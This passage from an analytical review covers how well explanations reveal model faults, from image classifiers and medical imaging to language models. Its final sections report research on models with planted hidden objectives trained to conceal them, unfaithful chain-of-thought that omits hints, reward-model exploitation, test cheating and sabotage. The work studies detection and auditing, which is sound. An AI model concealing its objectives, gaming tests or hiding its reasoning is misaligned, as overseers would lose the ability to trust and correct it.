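They then tested nine tools that generate pictures from scratch to show what drives the classifier towards a given class. Seven came from earlier work and two were new. Each of 1,000 participants saw pictures from one of these tools, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

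The best single tools were two versions of "robust feature-level adversaries" and a related tool, SNAFUE. The first two adjust an image generator until it draws a patch that makes the classifier give the chosen answer. Because a generator draws the patch, it tends to look like something a person can name. SNAFUE searches a collection of real pictures for ones that have a similar effect. Participants reached 49% with the best single tool, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, the report on a follow-up contest. They did slightly better when shown all nine tools' pictures together, but the difference was not significant. TABOR, one of the worst tools, had been designed specifically to recover triggers, though mainly ones of a few pixels.

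A score of 49% includes lucky guesses. If a share k of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger, and the rest were random guesses, then k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k is about 42%. This is higher than the recall of 23% in the StarCraft experiment, but the task was much easier. The tools received the target class in advance, and participants chose from a list that contained the right answer. A tester who suspected nothing would have to examine up to 1,000 classes without a list. Participants also were not given a sound model to examine, so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

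The 2024 contest came closer to a tester's real job. It produced a new record on the original 12 triggers and also asked entrants to identify four secret ones by any method. Entrants had no list of options, but they knew which wrong answer each trigger produced. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon, for an average recall of 75%.

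Both perfect entries compared the faulty classifier with a sound one. One of them, TextCAVs, measured how sensitive each classifier was to a long list of words and reported the words that mattered much more to the faulty one. The approach is clever, but it requires a sound classifier. For a natural fault there may be none, because a second model trained on the same data would probably learn the same fault. Two classifiers trained on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures, for example, might both rely on the copyright mark, and comparing them would not reveal the fault.

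### Are planted faults like real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, or stranger. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark, because planting a trigger tends to create a very strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

If that is right, success on planted faults proves little, but failure is more worrying, because a saliency tool that can't mark a smiley face in plain view is unlikely to reveal a subtle dependence on lighting. The strength of the link also doesn't fully explain which faults the tools reveal. The visual styles fooled the classifier 82% to 100% of the time, yet no tool in the 2023 study helped people identify them, and they were still hard to identify in the 2024 contest. The ordinary objects fooled it only 31% to 43% of the time, and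 several tools revealed them. Whether a person can recognise and name the trigger seems to matter at least as much as how strongly the model responds to it.

The objection that planted faults are strange is harder to answer, because strangeness could make a fault either easier or harder to find. If a fork in an image makes the classifier label it "cicada", the error is obvious once somebody sees it, but nobody would think to test for it. An experienced engineer might check forest backgrounds without any explanation, because other classifiers have relied on backgrounds. Experiments with odd triggers may therefore understate how well a good tester can find natural faults.

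Planted and natural faults are also less distinct than the objection implies. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural trojans" from shortcuts in their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit these just like planted triggers. They add that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix such flaws. This is some reason to think that skill at finding planted faults carries over to natural ones, but a test in which the same people looked for both kinds would be more convincing.

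Explanations have revealed natural faults. Samek and Müller describe a method that sorts a classifier's heat maps into groups of similar ones. Applied to the PASCAL VOC horse pictures, it found four strategies. One group of maps marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Sorting many maps can show a pattern that a tester would miss by looking at them one at a time. The method found the tag because the available pictures contained it, which was the easier condition in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Nobody knows how many other faults the classifier had, so this case cannot be used to estimate what share of faults explanations find.

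## Chest X-rays: explaining a diagnosis or validating the system

When air leaks into the space around a lung, the lung can collapse. This is called a pneumothorax, and doctors usually look for it on a chest X-ray. In DARPA's programme, the Rutgers team and GE Healthcare worked on an AI system that diagnoses it. Turek presented their explanations as a way to help developers verify and validate the system and to help radiologists understand its individual decisions.

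*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of seven radiology residents and one medical student. No developers took part.

### Choosing examples by Bayesian teaching

The explanations were X-rays from the training data, each with a saliency map. To choose them, Folke and colleagues used Bayesian teaching, which treats the AI as a teacher and the user as a learner. Good examples are those from which the learner would probably reach the AI's own conclusion:

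P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) P_T(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) P_T(D′)

Θ is the decision to be explained, such as "this X-ray shows a pneumothorax", and D is a set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who has seen only D reaches that decision, and P_T(D) is any prior preference for certain sets, such as small ones. The sum runs over all the sets D′ the teacher could choose. Suppose the teacher has only two sets to choose from and no prior preference between them. If the learner reaches the AI's decision with probability 0.9 after the first set and 0.3 after the second, the teacher picks the first with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

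The learner in the formula was a program that stood in for the radiologist. The AI's neural network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a pneumothorax, and a final rule then decides whether enough pixels have a high probability. The program had to learn this rule from four X-rays: one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one missed case. The software drew 10,000 such sets at random and chose one that led the program to the AI's decision with near certainty. This doesn't show whether the same four X-rays would teach a radiologist anything, because a radiologist has years of experience and doesn't learn by fitting a threshold.

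### Predicting the algorithm better than the condition

In the first part of the study, participants diagnosed eight X-rays themselves. For each one, they then saw four examples with the AI's answers and the correct answers, along with the saliency map of the X-ray they had just diagnosed. Finally, they predicted the AI's diagnosis, and on average they were right on six of the eight. According to Turek, radiologists could predict the algorithm more effectively than the condition.

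Folke and colleagues chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four, although its usual accuracy is about 90%. A participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the AI would agree would therefore have predicted only four of its answers correctly. Participants did better than that, so they probably learned something from the explanations. But the saliency map showed the pixel probabilities that the AI uses to calculate its answer, and a large bright patch nearly reveals that answer. Nobody made predictions without the explanations, so we can't tell from the study what the examples added.

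This result is of little help for either of the uses that Turek described. A radiologist doesn't need to predict the AI's answer, because they can see it, but they do need to know whether it is right. Someone who can predict the answer but is unsure about the patient is poorly equipped to catch a mistake. A developer would benefit if people could predict which kinds of X-ray the AI gets wrong, but these participants predicted one answer at a time with the map in front of them, and a developer can get each answer by running the AI.

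The second part came closer to both uses of explanations. Participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases when it was right (72%) and in 25 of 64 when it was wrong (39%), so they could partly tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. Adding the examples to the saliency maps made no reliable difference, and every version of the task included the maps. Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis, which they could have done without an explanation. They gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications.

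A few written comments would have interested a developer more. In some cases, participants refused to certify the AI even though its diagnosis was right. One reason they gave was that it had been doing badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs that had been operated on. A developer can test this hypothesis by counting the AI's errors on X-rays taken after surgery.

### A biased model and its heat maps

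In a much larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

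Each clinician judged two patients without AI and then six with ratings from an AI model. Three of the six ratings came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. The University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

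Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy when they used the AI, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could therefore be slightly harmful or large enough to undo more than half the loss. But if the maps had let clinicians notice the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model than with the standard one, where they added 1.5 points. Clinicians who realised the ratings were worthless could also have ignored them and scored about 73%.

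The maps did contain a clue that the diagnosis was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, sorts explanations into four types by whether the advice is right and whether radiologists judge the explanation good. A good explanation is "convincing" if the advice is right and "misleading" if it is wrong. A poor explanation is "confusing" if the advice is right and "revealing" if it is wrong. A map that marks bones to support a false diagnosis of pneumonia should be revealing. But to benefit from it, a clinician has to see that the marked bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the rating is unfounded, and then make the diagnosis without it.

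Heat maps may still be useful to testers. Each clinician saw three biased ratings mixed with three sound ones. A tester with the same model could look at hundreds of maps, wonder why so many mark bones, and compare the model's errors in patients over and under 80.

In other studies of clinicians, explanations also added little beyond the AI's answer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, but the increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested several levels of explanation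 on 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnostic accuracy.

Asking clinicians which explanations they prefer would not have exposed the biased model either. The survey *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) classed an explanation as accurate if it matched clinicians' expectations and ways of thinking. This definition describes plausibility, so a map that correctly showed a pneumonia model relying on bones would have counted as inaccurate.

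### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups announced AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to find out what these systems had learned.

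The first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with more than 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. The second contained only X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, which should have made it safer. Detectors trained on the first dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Detectors trained on the second dataset also did badly on X-rays from outside it.

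DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler models generalised no better. The Spanish X-rays might have been harder to classify, since a patient can test positive and have clear lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. By this point they had shown, without explaining any diagnosis, that the detectors were unreliable in new hospitals and that shortcuts were the most likely cause, though they did not yet know which shortcuts.

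To find features the system might be using, the researchers applied a version of integrated gradients that compares each X-ray with many reference X-rays instead of one blank image. Some of the resulting saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the image, or the edges of the image.

The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed the letters and changed the borders. The redrawn X-rays show differences between the two groups, but the detectors might have ignored those differences. DeGrave and colleagues ran the detectors on the redrawn X-rays and the answers reliably switched, which made the pictures evidence about the detectors too.

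The researchers got their most direct evidence by editing X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the effect of the markers was significantly larger than chance would explain. They tested only one pair of X-rays, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, although shoulder position has no bearing on whether someone has COVID-19.

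The saliency maps had highlighted these features, but may not have been needed to find them. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays from each source, they could see differences in the markers and borders with the naked eye. An engineer who worried about the mixed sources from the start could have found the same suspect features that way.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* extends the idea of examining the data by training "detectives", models that each look for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A detective can only test for a shortcut that somebody has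 already thought of, whereas a saliency map can mark a feature that nobody had listed. But saliency maps are poor at revealing properties of a whole image, as the experiment with blurred backgrounds showed, so the two methods should catch different faults.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. If men make up a larger share of COVID-19 patients than of other patients at both hospitals, a detector that detects a patient's sex will do better than chance at both. Separate networks the researchers trained could identify sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside data. Differences in patients' positions also carried over from one dataset to the other. So the half of the performance that remained on outside data might not all come from signs of disease.

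From this they conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. That is probably right, though they did not measure how much the remaining shortcuts contributed. They also conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, which goes further than their evidence. Developers do need a way to find out what a model relies on, but in this study much of that evidence came from edited X-rays, averages and separate networks.

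### The argument for validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) draw almost the opposite lesson in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Their argument has three premises:

1. People want medical AI to explain itself because they expect explanations to create trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias.
2. Current methods are unlikely to achieve these goals in decisions about individual patients.
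3. Rigorous internal and external validation, meaning tests on new patients from the original source and from elsewhere, is a more direct way to achieve them.

They conclude that developers should concentrate on validation, and they warn against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. They recommend this in the absence of suitable explanation methods, so better methods would be a reason to reconsider.

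The second premise has held up well. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reason for it: users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible and fall back on intuition. Two years after Ghassemi and colleagues made the argument, the clinicians in the Jabbour study behaved much as it predicts. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations beyond the single patient. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, recommends them for auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases.

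The third premise is weaker. Validation can give separate error rates for women and men or for young and old patients, which no heat map can do. But the COVID-19 detectors show that a model can keep some of its accuracy in a new hospital for reasons unrelated to the disease.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) raises a more general objection to relying on explanations. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm, A, that classifies skin cancers, and a second program, P, that explains A's results by the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor looks at the heat map or decision tree from P and believes that it represents the inner workings of A. That belief needs justification, but P is also an algorithm, and the doctor cannot follow its calculations any better than those of A. A third program to explain P would have the same problem. They conclude that explanation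 only moves the opacity from one algorithm to the next.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative is *computational reliabilism*, the view that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, and that people can establish its reliability without following its calculations. They think a justified treatment requires a reliable diagnosis, but that the doctor must also work out what is desirable for the patient.

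We find the positive half of this argument more convincing than the negative half. If outside tests can justify trust in A, they can also justify trust in P. DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test on their saliency maps when they swapped the side markers. Experiments with planted faults are also outside tests of explanation programs, and many saliency methods did badly in them. That is a good reason to distrust those methods, but not every explanation. If the diagnostic model is simple enough to read, there is no second program to doubt, so the regress never starts.

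### What validation can miss

Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations cannot replace validation, but they see no need to choose between the two. Validation, like the 3/n bound, covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. They point out that clinical trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and can go out of date quickly. Trials are also slow and expensive, so it would help if explanations let developers discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins.

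They also think that the second premise applies to some kinds of data more than others. A single pixel means nothing, so if a heat map marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the AI recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, and a clinician may be able to judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. Clinicians can report strange reasons, and their reports may reveal a fault in the whole system. This is a sensible way to connect the user's work with the tester's, though the Jabbour study suggests that many clinicians would not notice anything to report, at least with images.

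The best-known case for explanation comes from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, which described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In the health records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were *less* likely to die, so a model trained on those records learned that asthma lowers the risk. These patients died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and gave them intensive treatment, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model might have sent such patients home.

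Validation on past records would not have caught this. Wherever doctors give asthma patients extra care, the records contain the same pattern, so a model that uses it predicts more accurately. The predictions become dangerous once doctors use them to decide who gets that care. A trial could have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after patients had been harmed. The researchers found it because one of the models consisted of rules they could read, and they decided against a more accurate neural network because it might have contained similar mistakes that they could not see. Caruana and colleagues recommended models that add up a separate, visible contribution from each factor, so that doctors can find a misleading one and developers can correct it.

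Ghassemi and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. The explanation described the whole model rather than one patient's result, and people saw it while they were still deciding whether to use the model. They also had to know how hospitals treat asthma, because the rule did not show that the treatment was responsible. The case is a strong argument against relying on past records alone, but it does not support showing a heat map with every X-ray.

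Regulators have nevertheless taken an interest in explanations for clinicians. According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The EU's AI Act also has transparency requirements. Cinà and colleagues think the field may be too immature for regulators to strictly require explanation techniques. They suggest that regulators allow such techniques without prescribing one, and ask developers to justify their choice. A developer who offered heat maps as a safeguard against bias would then have to explain why they should work better than those in the Jabbour study.

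## Language models: stated reasoning and audits for hidden behaviour

Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanations was that they come from a second program, which the doctor understands no better than the first. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write the reasons for a diagnosis itself when a doctor asks. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, because working in steps makes them more accurate on complex problems. This text reads like a colleague thinking aloud, and a user may well find it satisfying. But the model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that those reasons determined the answer.

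### The hint test

To test whether stated reasoning is faithful, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They ask the question again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

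If the hint changes 40 of 100 answers to C, and the reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because there was no influence to report. The hint serves the same purpose as a planted fault in an image classifier.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a less obvious cue, a black square that appears next to the correct answer in each worked example and next to a wrong answer in the final question.

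In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six types of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so users might rate it higher on satisfaction scales, which ask whether an explanation is detailed and complete. When further training made a model exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

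### The 2026 measurements

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, each pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% across all 10,276 answers that the hints influenced, and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

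These rates look much better than Chen's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated between the studies, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge matters a great deal even within Young's study, which classified every influenced answer in two ways. In one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three language models voted on the cases where it found none.

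| Hint | Faithful, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, by word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

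The word search counts any matching mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, even if the reasoning then gives an unrelated argument for the answer. That may account for much of the gap in the second row. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore say who or what judged it. (The sixth hint moved the target answer to first place without adding any text, and Young left it out of these rates.)

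Young also found that in 34% of the 29,880 runs with the five written hints, the answer changed to the wrong option that the hint suggested. An engineer can learn from this, without using a judge or reading any reasoning, that one misleading sentence often changes these models' answers. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with what the hint said, since adding any sentence to a question can alter an uncertain answer. Young did no runs with a neutral sentence, which would have shown how often that happens.

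A tester can treat the faithfulness rate as a measure of recall, the share of hint-driven answers that a careful reader of the reasoning could catch. It doesn't show how often a user will be misled, because that also depends on how often hints change the model's answers. Hints changed 22.4% of Seed-1.6-Flash's answers, and its faithfulness rate was 39.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 44.6% and 68.3%. Multiplying the share of answers changed by the share of unfaithful cases gives about 14% of hinted runs for both models. This is approximate because the rates at which hints changed answers include the sixth hint. A user would therefore encounter an unacknowledged change about as often with either model, despite Qwen's much higher faithfulness rate.

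Whether the reader sees the reasoning or only the final answer makes an even bigger difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, from 12 open-weight models. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who reads only the final answers would learn about the hint in about a third of cases, while an engineer with the full reasoning could find it in 88%.

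Young describes this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. That may read too much into it, since final answers are supposed to be short and usually leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, users can't learn from the final answer what the model recognised.

The engineer's advantage also depends on the reasoning staying informative in newer models. OpenAI's September 2026 *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

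### Is an omission a false explanation?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a network with billions of parameters, so it may leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. Then they applied two other tests to the same cases. One replaces the entire reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes, which would show that the reasoning was contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The other test makes the model unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checks for the same change.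 For one model, at least half of the testable cases passed.

These results show that a model's written reasoning often affects its answer, but reasoning that affects the answer can still mislead. Suppose a model reads the professor's opinion, writes a bogus argument for C, and then answers C because of the argument. Deleting the argument may change the answer, so the reasoning passes the test. But an engineer who reads it will look for the fault in the argument instead of in the model's deference to professors.

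Zaman and Srivastava also generated many versions of the reasoning for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 versions mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Generating more versions made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

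The 90% figure is less reassuring for a user than it sounds, because a user normally sees only one version. If each version had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of about 13% would be enough to produce roughly that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. An engineer can generate 16 versions and read them all, so this finding is useful mainly for testing.

Calling an explanation incomplete also doesn't excuse false statements in it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

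*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether 16 frontier models need each step of their reasoning to reach their answers, without using hints. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning decorative. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary on school mathematics problems. However, an unnecessary step isn't always false. A model that can tell at once whether a film review is positive doesn't need to write down its reasons, but the reasons it writes may still be the right ones.

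Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, and they are right. But leaving out the cause is still a serious defect for a tester who wants to know why answers go wrong, even if it isn't called unfaithfulness.

### A model with a hidden objective

A hint affects one answer, but developers also worry about faults that affect a model's behaviour in general and that the model doesn't reveal when asked. An alignment audit is a search for such faults. To test whether audits work, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked teams of people to find it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

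The objective was to please a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models can have biases, and a language model may learn to exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, summarise how the original team trained this in:

1. They trained the model on generated documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations at the end of an answer.
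2. They trained it on example answers, and then by reinforcement learning, to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

One of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that this kind of training can distort a model's behaviour. A model that tries to please reward models therefore has a reason to conceal that objective.

Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective. This shows that an audit can find a hidden fault of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about which tools were responsible for the success, because there were only four teams and each could attempt the audit only once, since afterwards they knew the answer.

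Other results help show how much unusual prompts could reveal about the model. Marks and colleagues gave it the beginning of a text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour and had it write the rest. In 11.4% of attempts, it wrote something about the biases of reward models. At that rate, 25 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one such text. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, the rate was 1.2%, so the same chance would require about 250 attempts. Neither method involves looking inside the model, but someone still has to notice that the text matters.

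In the replication, which used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, both methods almost completely failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example when it added needless decimal places or told the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents about the biases.

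The researchers knew what they were looking for, so this result is a weaker success for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, than it seems. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and an auditor who saw only that label might have passed over it. The researchers ran no auditing game themselves and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

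Searching the training data is a third way to find the biases. It is very direct in this case because the documents describe the biases in plain words, but few natural faults are described this way. Outside testers also often can't see the training data.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version of the game in which AI agents replace the human teams, each starting without knowing the objective. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and failed mostly because it fixed on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another program pooled their findings, they found it 42% of the time. For comparison, if four independent agents each had a 13% chance, there would be a 43% chance that at least one was right, but someone would have to know which one.

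Anthropic says that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning the game. In one example, an agent looked at the model's internal features, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning it. The interpretability tool supplied a hypothesis that the agent could then test, much like the heat map and the desert trials for the invented vehicle detector. The summary gives no success rate for each tool, so it doesn't show how much interpretability added to searching the data and questioning the model. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, which may have raised their scores.

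### Do good tools make good auditors?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise given only to researchers at Anthropic. They trained models on either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it, then used a milder or a stricter method to train them not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

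Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter method of training against confession reduced the share of test prompts on which models confessed from about 51% to about 2% for models that had learned from documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those that had learned from conversations.

The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. Some of the results were:

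| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
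| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Without the helper model, they were no better than chat alone, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. The helper model seems to have made sure that the agent used its tool thoroughly, much as the review procedure did in the StarCraft study.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder method of discouraging confession. On these models, the five tools that worked on model internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made results slightly worse on models trained with the stricter method. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

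Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an auditor. They ran it on a model and asked a language model whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the auditing agent, and the researchers suggest three reasons.

Agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where an agent could have the model continue plain text without a helper, the agent never did so. Tools can also distract agents. Models adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time following these up. Agents also sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For one model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the inputs and outputs of programming problems. The agents responded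 with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

The last of these matters most for anyone who evaluates explanations. Auditors could still fail to find a fault even if a developer showed that a tool's output contains the answer and users found that output clear. The agent in this experiment was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a person or a stronger model might have made better use of the evidence. That is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but not to rely on tests of the tool alone.

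Even with the best result, an audit that finds nothing leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and that someone can check all ten of the agent's guesses without error. If an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. For the hardest group, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%.

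Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often auditors accuse a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that included sound models. Two of its five models were sound, and the other three sometimes sabotaged work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated tool produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and tasks, with scores and summaries. A human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

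With the automated report alone, the auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage, but the overall report lost it among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A manager who read only the overall report would have had a tidy explanation of each model's general behaviour, but two of those explanations would have been badly incomplete.

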